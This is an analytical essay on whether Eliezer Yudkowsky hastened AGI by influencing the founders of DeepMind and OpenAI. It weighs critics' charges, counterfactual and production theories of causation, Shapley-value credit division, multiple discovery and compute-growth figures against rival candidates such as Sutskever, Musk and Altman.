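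Other readers doubted that cooperation would have lasted anyway. One observed that humanity only "kinda sorta" cooperates on nuclear weapons, carbon emissions and vaccines, and expected AI to be harder because it was cheap to build, offered a large strategic advantage and advanced quickly. The first reason is much weaker now that a single company can sign deals for more than a trillion dollars' worth of computing, but the other two still hold. Another reader thought the race had long been out of control, with nobody even knowing all the competitors. The chief defender of Yudkowsky's charge conceded that an arms race may have been inevitable, and that it would have been about as bad if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind.

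That concession weakens the case against Musk more than the case against Yudkowsky. If any second laboratory would have started the race, OpenAI's founders were merely early, and so was whoever helped DeepMind get started. Yudkowsky had a personal reason to put the turning point in 2015, since he played a part in DeepMind's first funding but not in OpenAI's launch. He may still be right that things went wrong in 2015, and Scott Alexander made much the same complaint about OpenAI.

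In the profile that DT Next reprinted in 2025, Yudkowsky told Roose that OpenAI's management was "noticeably worse than the pack" and that some of Anthropic's employees were noticeably better. He added that none of this makes a difference and that the law should treat all the companies alike. If so, it hardly matters that he helped DeepMind rather than a less careful laboratory, and the harm he did depends on how much he shortened the time before AGI. He no longer likes to make such estimates. "What is this obsession with timelines?" he asked Roose, comparing them to astrological signs.

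At a gathering of Yudkowsky's readers in the Bay Area, Julia Longoria, the host of Vox's podcast series *Good Robot*, asked him whether he was gratified that his ideas had entered the mainstream. The conversation appears in The TED AI Show's *The magic intelligence in the sky* (2025). Yudkowsky replied that this had happened in "catastrophic" circumstances. He said he had wanted to stop things from going terribly, and they were going terribly. "I did not get the thing I wanted," he told her. He was judging the outcome and didn't discuss whether his own writing had helped bring it about.

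### An older charge

Altman wasn't the first to suggest that people who feared AI had hastened it. In 2021 Alexander Berger, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, relayed the physicist Michael Nielsen's view on a podcast run by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists. Nielsen thought that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI had been to "cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI" and speed up progress in general. Berger neither endorsed this view nor assumed that faster progress was bad, but he complained that effective altruists had hardly grappled with the possibility. The issue involved his own foundation, which had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

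Nielsen wasn't trying to discredit the risk writers. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), a talk on how to navigate the dangers of superintelligence, began with Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test that yielded 15 megatons instead of the six its designers expected. But Nielsen's charge, as Berger reported it, has a problem with dates. Effective altruism took its name in 2011, a year after DeepMind began, so the movement can't have led to the company's founding. The charge makes much more sense as a claim about the people around Yudkowsky's institute, who were already holding conferences in 2006.

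Altman made a sharper version of the same charge, blaming or thanking one man instead of a movement. He may well have heard the charge before. According to a LessWrong reader, he had by then given two talks to followers of Scott Alexander's blog, and people in that audience had been arguing about OpenAI for years. He may have got the DeepMind story from them rather than from Thiel, in which case his post doesn't independently confirm it.

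Critics outside the movement repeated the charge in 2025. In his essay "The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers", Ben Landau-Taylor argued that the risk writers had inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading laboratories by spreading the belief that superintelligence was achievable and supremely powerful. The commentator Matthew Yglesias made the charge against MIRI in particular. Cade Metz was working on a book about the ideas behind DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

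Unlike Nielsen, Landau-Taylor doubts that superintelligence is much of a threat. He rates the premises of the argument for extinction from "pretty likely but not proven" down to "very unlikely but not disproven". He wrote that the founders had been inspired to make the greatest AI breakthroughs of his lifetime. That is a terrible accusation to anyone who expects AI to kill everyone, but otherwise it means the doomers accidentally did the world a favour. Landau-Taylor's history is close to Altman's, though he uses it to argue that the risk writers are bad at strategy.

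He expects them to repeat the mistake with governments. If they persuade Washington that AI is the key to the future and too dangerous for private companies, he argued, the government will take over the research for military purposes rather than stop it. Roose's profile gives this some support, since Roose reported that the Trump administration was set on accelerating AI. But Roose also reported that "doomer" had become a term of abuse in Washington, so doomers probably didn't talk the administration into it. Like the founders, the government seems to have believed that AI would be powerful without accepting that its development had to stop.

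Landau-Taylor also asked why going slower would make people more careful. The risk writers who replied to him said they mostly want more time for technical work, which accumulates even if institutions never improve. That is a good answer, although some of them aren't optimistic about the technical work either. One guessed that he would have about a 25% chance of success even with a century to build up the field.

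### How a warning becomes an invitation

Landau-Taylor's and Altman's claims both need an explanation of how people can read a warning and do the opposite. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who found Yudkowsky's writing through his Harry Potter novel when she was 15, gives one on The TED AI Show. In her account, Yudkowsky had to persuade people first that an AI smarter than humans was possible, perhaps within their lifetimes, and then that nobody should build one until they knew how to do it safely. Around 2010 most people didn't believe the first argument, so he had to make both. Some of the people he convinced accepted the first argument but not the second.

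Piper's explanation fits the founders' emails better than the idea that they simply ignored Yudkowsky. It also means that the side effect was hard to avoid, because nobody can warn people about a machine without first convincing them that someone could build it. But it doesn't show how many of the people Yudkowsky convinced would otherwise have stayed sceptical. The same programme is one of the few places where anyone discusses Altman's remark directly. It covers both the acceleration claim and the Nobel Prize comment, and one speaker calls Altman "a little cruel" for making them. Nielsen and Berger were speaking before Altman made the remark, and most later critics have argued about the movement as a whole. Hardly anyone has defended or attacked Altman's ranking of Yudkowsky above everyone else.

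The best objection to the charge is that the idea of machines turning on their makers was already widespread. Hundreds of millions of people had seen it in fiction without reading LessWrong. A reader commenting on *The AI people have been right a lot* asked what Yudkowsky and Soares had added to *Terminator*, *The Matrix*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Dune*.

But films don't lead many people to found laboratories. Davis, a writer who has followed Yudkowsky since the 2000s, asked Metz why Yudkowsky had caught on in a way that Ray Kurzweil, who promised much the same future, had not. Davis thought people in Silicon Valley were fluent in the language of science and found Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning credible, while Kurzweil's promises of immortality reminded them of religion. Michael Vassar, who once ran Yudkowsky's institute, had a less flattering explanation. He told Metz that demand for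 apocalyptic warnings had grown faster than the credit people earn for correct predictions, and that Kurzweil had the better record. By either account, Yudkowsky influenced programmers in a way that Hollywood didn't.

### Better these founders than others

Some risk writers accept that Yudkowsky helped to create the AI laboratories and think he did well. One of them wrote that having OpenAI and DeepMind in the lead was "way better" than he had expected ten years earlier, when he thought AGI would come out of the finance industry or "blind mercenary" outfits such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. He added that Eliezer "is the one who moved the path". Another imagined the alternative as AGI arriving five years later, with more spare computing power and in the hands of people who didn't care about the danger. Few, if any, risk writers come closer to Altman's suggestion that Yudkowsky might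 one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

Some facts support the argument. Altman arranged a dinner in Menlo Park in 2015 to discuss starting a laboratory, and the guests included Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, who all went on to do important work on AI safety at OpenAI. A finance company probably wouldn't have invited them. But by 2021 all three had left, along with many colleagues. One participant in the LessWrong debate added that OpenAI's safety researchers could probably have got jobs at DeepMind if OpenAI hadn't existed.

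The contrast with mercenary companies has also weakened. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, and Microsoft put large sums into OpenAI. Careful founders can make a difference inside a big company, but they depend on money and computers from people who expect something in return.

Founders who worry about AI risk also tend to add competitors, since each can believe that he is more careful than the others. When Musk began planning a rival to OpenAI in early 2023, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *AI 2*, an issue of his newsletter, that Musk had "freaked out about AI again" and chosen the worst possible response. Around the same time, Musk admitted that he might have done some things to accelerate AI. Amodei and Olah, who had worried about safety at OpenAI, left and helped to found Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main rivals.

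In late February 2023, Yudkowsky warned people frightened by his predictions that many of the things they could do to relieve their angst would be "actively counterproductive". Musk's career in AI is an obvious example.

Some people reject, on moral grounds, the defense that somebody else would have built AGI anyway. One commenter on the founders' emails quoted the New Testament's warning that temptations are bound to come, "but woe to anyone through whom they come". He argued that you can accept that AGI is coming and still refuse to hasten it. That is a serious reply to anyone who founded a lab because somebody else would have. It applies less well to Yudkowsky, who was trying to prevent the harm and didn't set out to do it first. The question for him is whether he should have foreseen what his readers would do.

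Others thought the recriminations were harmful. When Yudkowsky attacked Musk in 2021, one effective altruist objected that OpenAI and Musk were both important to the future of AI, so public attacks made cooperation less likely and gained little. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) called for "less vilification of OpenAI", three months after Altman's post. Yudkowsky had less reason to hold back, because he no longer expected the companies to make AI safe and wanted governments to stop them.

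### Right about the danger

A third view is that the warnings were worth giving even if they had bad side effects, because they were true. The journalist Dylan Matthews complained in a 2015 Vox article that speculation about AI was distracting effective altruists. In *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, Matthews (2026) admitted that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" he had been wrong. He credited the people he had criticised with being willing to believe that AI could be a huge deal, rather than with a correct forecast, since they had disagreed among themselves. That willingness led some of them to choose careers that later proved important.

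One of Matthews's examples is Olah, who pioneered the study of what goes on inside neural networks and helped to found Anthropic. Olah showed foresight, but he equally illustrates Landau-Taylor and Nielsen's complaint, because the belief that made him study AI safety also helped to produce another leading AI company. Matthews shows that the early worriers deserve respect for their judgement, but whether they made the world safer is a separate question, because people can be right about a danger and still bring it closer.

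A commenter on *What just happened* asked which activities had done the harm. He thought that MIRI's research hadn't made the situation significantly worse, but that Open Philanthropy's funding of OpenAI had, at least according to writers he admired. He also asked whether the world would really be better off if no competent team had ever tried to solve alignment. The question is fair, but it concerns only the research. Altman credited Yudkowsky with inspiring people and helping DeepMind to raise money, and neither depended on MIRI's mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves judged their earlier efforts to be failures and wound down most of the research.

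The reader who brought up *Terminator* was equally unimpressed by the rest of the movement. He argued that recent progress in chatbots might have led the Pope and the United Nations to speak out about superintelligence even if there had been no risk writers. He also saw no strong evidence that the movement's direct work had made AI less likely to cause a catastrophe. If he is right, risk writers would also be cleared of much of Altman's charge. Those who want credit for alarming the Pope will find it harder to deny that they also inspired Altman and Musk, who were reading about AI risk years earlier and started a laboratory because of their fears.

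## What would show that he did more than anyone?

Altman ranked Yudkowsky above everyone else, yet all three of his reasons concern Yudkowsky alone. To get from the reasons to the ranking, he needs an argument with three steps:

1. Yudkowsky influenced the people who founded DeepMind and OpenAI.
2. By founding those laboratories, they made AGI arrive sooner than it otherwise would have.
3. Nobody else made AGI arrive sooner by as much.

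Suppose everything Altman listed is true on the strongest reading. Yudkowsky got the founders interested in AGI, DeepMind would have had no money without him, and OpenAI would never have started. That would show only that he influenced the founders. Google might have reached AGI just as soon without either laboratory, in which case Yudkowsky affected who builds AGI but not when. Even if the two laboratories did hasten AGI by two years, someone else may have hastened it by five years.

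### Two kinds of cause

Most people would test whether Yudkowsky caused something by asking whether it would have happened without him. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on that test in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) quotes his view that a cause must make "a difference from what would have happened without it".

The test gives the wrong answer when there is a backup. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, the philosopher Ned Hall imagines Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and smashes it, but Billy's would have smashed it a moment later. Suzy broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her. Hall concluded that people use the word "cause" for two different relations. One is dependence, where the effect would not have happened without the cause. The other is production,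 where the cause brings the effect about, whether or not something else would have done so otherwise.

Yudkowsky's introduction at Thiel's party resembles Suzy's throw. He caused the meeting, but many other guests could have introduced the founders to Thiel, so the meeting hardly depended on him.

An event can also depend on someone who does nothing to produce it. In another of Hall's examples, Suzy is flying a bomber, and Billy, her escort, shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. The fight takes place hundreds of miles away, and she never notices it. The bombing depends on Billy, though he does nothing to her plane or to the target. Yudkowsky may have helped DeepMind in a similar way, by removing an obstacle before its founders ran into it. Most investors in 2010 would have dismissed AGI as science fiction, but by then he had spent years giving Thiel reasons to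 take it seriously.

To accelerate AGI is to make it arrive earlier, so Altman's claim is about how much the date of AGI depends on Yudkowsky. In 2000 Lewis revised his theory of causation to cover when and how an event happens as well as whether it happens, and critics thought the revision counted too many things as causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Jonathan Bennett's example of December rain that delays a forest fire from January until February. Bennett thought common sense would call the rain a cause of the delay but not of the fire. Yudkowsky could likewise have caused AGI to come early without being a cause of AGI. Even an accurate account of how his ideas reached the founders wouldn't show how much the date depends on him.

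Such a story also proves less than it seems to because Hall uses "cause" in a deliberately broad sense, in which the Big Bang is probably among the causes of today's snowfall. In that sense Yudkowsky is certainly among the causes of whatever DeepMind and OpenAI go on to build, but so is whoever taught him to read. To rank the causes, Altman would need to say how much each contributed.

### When several causes are each enough

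Overdetermination is the extreme case, in which several causes were each enough to produce the effect. If several assassins shoot a man at the same moment and any one bullet would have killed him, his death doesn't depend on any single assassin. Lewis thought people had no clear intuitions about causation in such cases, and he declined to use the cases to test his theory.

Hassabis and Yudkowsky may each have been enough to make Musk afraid of AI. If so, he would still have been afraid if only one of them had influenced him.

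This makes Altman's ranking harder to prove but also less impressive. If nearly everyone is replaceable, nearly everyone's counterfactual contribution is close to zero, and someone who hastened AGI by a week could have done more to accelerate it than anyone else alive. Altman's readers probably imagined a much larger effect, and he didn't say how large he thought it was.

### An invented estimate

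Nobody knows what DeepMind's founders would have done without Yudkowsky, so any estimate has to be probabilistic. Lewis's theory allows for this. He imagined a bomb wired to a Geiger counter, with a dial that sets how likely the bomb is to go off. If you turn the dial up and the bomb explodes, you helped cause the explosion, even though it might have happened anyway.

The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that without Yudkowsky there is a 50% chance that DeepMind starts on time, a 30% chance that it starts one year late, and a 20% chance that it starts three years late. The expected delay is

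0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.9 years.

Most of that delay would not have carried over to AGI. If DeepMind had started late, other laboratories would have hired some of the same researchers and made some of the same discoveries, and DeepMind could have caught up by learning from them. If a tenth of the delay had carried over, Yudkowsky brought AGI forward by 0.09 years, or about 33 days. If half had, he brought it forward by 0.45 years, or over five months.

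On these numbers, there is an even chance that Yudkowsky made no difference to when DeepMind started, and two-thirds of the expected delay comes from the one-in-five chance that the founders would have lost three years without him. Two people who accept these numbers could therefore say, respectively, that he may well have changed nothing and that he saved DeepMind almost eleven months on average.

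According to *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, the computing power used to train the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. If we assume, as a simplification, that AGI arrives when training runs reach a certain size, bringing it forward by 33 days would require the largest training runs to be about 16% bigger than they would otherwise have been at the same date. Bringing it forward by 0.45 years would require them to be twice as big.

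A person who never built or bought a chip could only do that by getting other people interested in AGI a little earlier than they otherwise would have been. A 16% increase doesn't seem absurd for someone who helped two leading laboratories get started, but doubling everyone's training runs would be an extraordinary achievement for anybody.

The example leaves out OpenAI, which would need its own probabilities. OpenAI's founders were reacting partly to DeepMind, so adding the two results would count some of the time saved twice. You would also have to subtract any delay that Yudkowsky caused.

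### Dividing the credit

DeepMind needed both Thiel's money and a way to reach him, so Yudkowsky and Thiel have to share the credit for its first investment. The usual method is to compare what happened with what would have happened without each man, but Sempere argues in *Shapley values* (2019) that this counterfactual method gives strange answers when several people are involved.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that founding DeepMind in 2010 was worth 10 units of progress, and that it required both Thiel and one person to introduce the founders to him. If either had been missing, there would have been no gain, so each has a counterfactual contribution of 10. Their contributions add up to 20, although the total gain was 10.

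The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to avoid this. You imagine the contributors joining one at a time, credit each with the amount the total rises when they join, and average over every possible order. If Thiel joins first, he adds nothing and the introducer then adds 10. If the introducer joins first, Thiel adds 10, so each gets 5 on average. The EA Forum's *Shapley values* explains that these averages, known as Shapley values, always add up to the total gain.

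Now suppose that a second guest at the party could also have made the introduction. The three people can join in six orders. Thiel completes the set whenever at least one introducer has joined before him, which happens in four of the six, so his Shapley value is 6.67. Each introducer completes it only by joining second, after Thiel, which happens in one order, so each gets 1.67.

| Situation | Person | Counterfactual contribution | Shapley value |
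|---|---|---|---|
| One possible introducer | Thiel | 10 | 5 |
| | the introducer | 10 | 5 |
| Two possible introducers | Thiel | 10 | 6.67 |
| | each introducer | 0 | 1.67 |

In the party example, subtraction gives no credit to the guest who made the introduction. Shapley's method gives him some, but also gives some to the guest who stood by the drinks all evening. Neither method distinguishes the person who acted from the person who only could have, a distinction Hall drew by separating production from dependence.

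*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism*, an essay for effective altruists, calls Shapley's method "indisputably correct" for thinking about cooperation. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* makes a good case against letting every donor claim full credit for a joint success. But Shapley's method divides up a gain after the fact, while working out how much Yudkowsky accelerated AGI requires comparing when it arrives with when it would have arrived without him. Altman's sentence mixes the two, since "accelerate" calls for that comparison and "done more than anyone else" sounds like assigning credit.

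Subtraction also shows how Altman could sincerely have ranked Yudkowsky above himself. If OpenAI would never have existed without Yudkowsky, then everything OpenAI did to hasten AGI counts toward Yudkowsky's total, including Altman's own work there. Whatever Yudkowsky did for DeepMind would then put him ahead of Altman almost automatically.

But Musk would rank about as high by the same reasoning, since Altman gave him similar credit for OpenAI and Musk had also promoted DeepMind to Google. Thiel backed DeepMind, OpenAI and Yudkowsky's own institute, so Thiel's total should include part of Yudkowsky's. If everyone necessary to Yudkowsky's achievements gets full credit for them, his parents rank above him. Shapley's method avoids this by dividing the credit among them all, but then Yudkowsky's share shrinks with every other person OpenAI couldn't have done without.

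### Inventions that happen twice

How much any candidate accelerated AGI depends on how soon someone else would have done the same thing. Scholars have studied that question for other inventions. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for patents on the telephone on the same day. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), he also noticed that people had been arriving independently at the idea of multiple discovery since at least the early nineteenth century.

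The patent scholar Mark Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, went further and argued that two or more teams working independently invent almost every significant new technology, even the most celebrated ones, at roughly the same time. One history he cites credits eight people with inventing the steamboat, including Robert Fulton, whom Americans remember as its inventor. Lemley thought simultaneous invention happens because inventors draw on the same knowledge, respond to the same demand, and get the same cheap new components at the same moment. AI fits his explanation well, because researchers everywhere could buy the graphics chips that made large neural networks practical.

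Two critics, John Howells and Ron Katznelson, disputed Lemley's history, and he answered them in *Lemley Responds* (2011). More basically, a list of simultaneous inventions can't show how common they are, because it leaves out inventions that happened only once. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy looked for research that starts from all discoveries, or at least a fair sample, and found much lower rates than such lists suggest. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. Clancy assumed that people were halfway through their projects on average and doubled the figure to get about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where scientists register nearly every protein they solve in a shared database, separate teams had independently solved 2.9% of the proteins. Clancy estimated that about 0.02% of American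 patents faced a rival inventor.

He then asked how long the world would wait if the discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing the idea each year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody has done so after 20 years. So for an ordinary idea, the individual matters a lot. But more scientists work on ideas that look important. The protein cluster with the most submissions had almost 50 times as many as the typical one. If an important idea has a 10% chance each year of being published by somebody else, there is only a 12% chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years.

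Clancy concludes that the core of human knowledge would look much the same whoever had lived, but that the less central parts could easily have developed differently. The discoveries most at risk of being missed are important ones that didn't look important beforehand, because few people were trying to make them.

That last point is the best argument for Altman's ranking. In 2010 very few people with money thought that building AGI was a sensible goal, so someone who could convince them would have been hard to replace. By 2017 several of the richest companies in the world were competing to improve how computers handle language, and many researchers could have made a given breakthrough. Yudkowsky could therefore have mattered more than people who did far more difficult and impressive work, because he started earlier.

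But many others soon entered the field, once AlexNet had convinced investors. Anything Yudkowsky or anyone else added by taking AGI seriously early came mostly from a head start of two or three years.

Being early can also make little difference if nobody listens. A commenter on *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a LessWrong post that asks for discoveries nobody else was close to making, doubted that Gregor Mendel's work had mattered much. Scientists neglected his laws of heredity for decades, and then several of them rediscovered the laws independently. By contrast, Legg, Thiel and Brockman were all paying attention to Yudkowsky or his community before they did the things that made them important to AI.

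### The other candidates

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who built AlexNet in Toronto, have a strong claim because they affected the whole field at once. If they had failed, much of the delay would have carried through to AGI, whereas rivals could have made up for a missing DeepMind. But a Swiss group had won a contest for recognising traffic signs in 2011 with a similar neural network, also trained on graphics chips, and somebody would probably have done the same on a more famous test within a year or two. If AlexNet came a year early and half of that year carries through to AGI, the three researchers brought AGI forward by six months. That is slightly more than Yudkowsky did in the generous version of the invented estimate, but the credit would be split among three people.

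The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and its competitors, had eight authors, all of whom had worked on it at Google. Its central technique, attention, lets a model weigh which earlier words matter for the next one. A group that included Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal had published a version of attention in 2014, and many others were working on it. Clancy would expect someone else to have made this sort of discovery if these eight hadn't. The transformer may have mattered more to AGI than anything else on the list, and each of its authors may still have been easy to replace.

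Altman compared individuals, which favours Yudkowsky, because researchers share their achievements with colleagues while he mostly wrote alone. Sutskever still compares well, because he went from AlexNet to OpenAI, where, unlike Yudkowsky, he both influenced the decisions and did much of the work. Before ranking Yudkowsky above Sutskever, I would need some evidence that another Toronto graduate student could have taken Sutskever's place at each point.

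Better chips explain about a quarter of the doublings in the computing power used to train the largest AI models, and higher spending explains the rest. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, and that the cost of training the largest models rises about 3.5-fold a year. Together, these give roughly the fivefold annual growth in the computing power used for training. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, still has a better claim to having done the most than any single customer, because it opened its graphics chips to general programming in 2007, five years before AlexNet used them.

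Investors matter enormously as a group, but each one matters very little. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. If one of today's investors dropped out, others would probably buy the same chips. Thiel's $2 million is tiny by comparison, but in 2010 there was hardly anyone to take his place, which makes him a stronger candidate than people who have since spent thousands of times as much.

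Altman's claim leaves out his own role. His company's release of ChatGPT had a visible effect on AI chip sales. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. If it would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold in 2023 as well, the surge added nearly an extra year of growth. Nvidia's new H100 chip explains some of the surge, and other companies were developing their own chatbots. But even if ChatGPT accounts for only a third of it, Altman helped to bring chip sales forward by about four months. No one has comparable figures for Yudkowsky's effect.

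Higher chip sales don't necessarily bring AGI closer by the same amount, since companies use many of the chips to serve customers. Epoch AI also fits a single growth rate, four- to sixfold a year, to the largest training runs from 2020 onwards, a period that began well before ChatGPT. A steady trend over six eventful years suggests that many people drove the growth and that no one person determined its rate. It doesn't prove this, because OpenAI helped start the trend in 2020 by publishing evidence that bigger language models work better.

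On present evidence, Sutskever, Musk and Altman each have a better claim than Yudkowsky to have accelerated AGI the most. Musk and Altman did more for OpenAI than he did, even if he inspired them, and Sutskever also contributed to the science. Yudkowsky's claim is stronger only if he was necessary to OpenAI, and the founders' emails don't show that.

### What would change the estimate

Yudkowsky's contribution to DeepMind would look larger if Thiel said he would never have looked at an AI company without him, or if letters turned up from a dozen investors refusing DeepMind in 2010. It would look smaller if the founders turned out to have declined an offer from another investor that year. For OpenAI, the most useful document would be a message from 2014 or early 2015 in which Altman or Musk named the writing that had changed his mind, while another compliment from Altman would add almost nothing.

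Evidence about Google matters just as much. Google had the transformer, the chips and the money, but OpenAI released the chatbot that set off the boom. If Google's internal plans from 2018 to 2022 showed no intention of training very large language models, OpenAI and everyone it depended on would look hard to replace. If Google was a few months behind and merely cautious about releasing its products, OpenAI mostly changed which company went first.

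Researchers could also measure how quickly other developers catch up with the leaders. Epoch AI found that models whose weights anyone can download have trailed the best private models by about four months on average since January 2026. That gap probably understates how much the leading companies speed up progress, because their followers learn from them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes "four minute mile" effects, in which one laboratory's breakthrough convinces others that it is possible and they work hard to copy it. Without a leader, they might take much longer than four months to make the same advance.

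The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic offer a rough test of how much one laboratory's delay postpones AGI. If their competitors keep up the same pace and the two companies soon recover the lost ground, the effect is very small, and the invented estimate should use a fraction closer to a tenth than a half. The comparison with 2010 is loose, because a laboratory that pauses keeps the staff and knowledge that one starting three years late would lack.

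Finally, somebody would have to look for the people Yudkowsky steered away from advancing AI and weigh them against those who joined AI companies because of him. The first group is harder to find, because accounts of the industry don't include people who read him and became doctors instead, or who spent ten years on safety research that made no model more capable.
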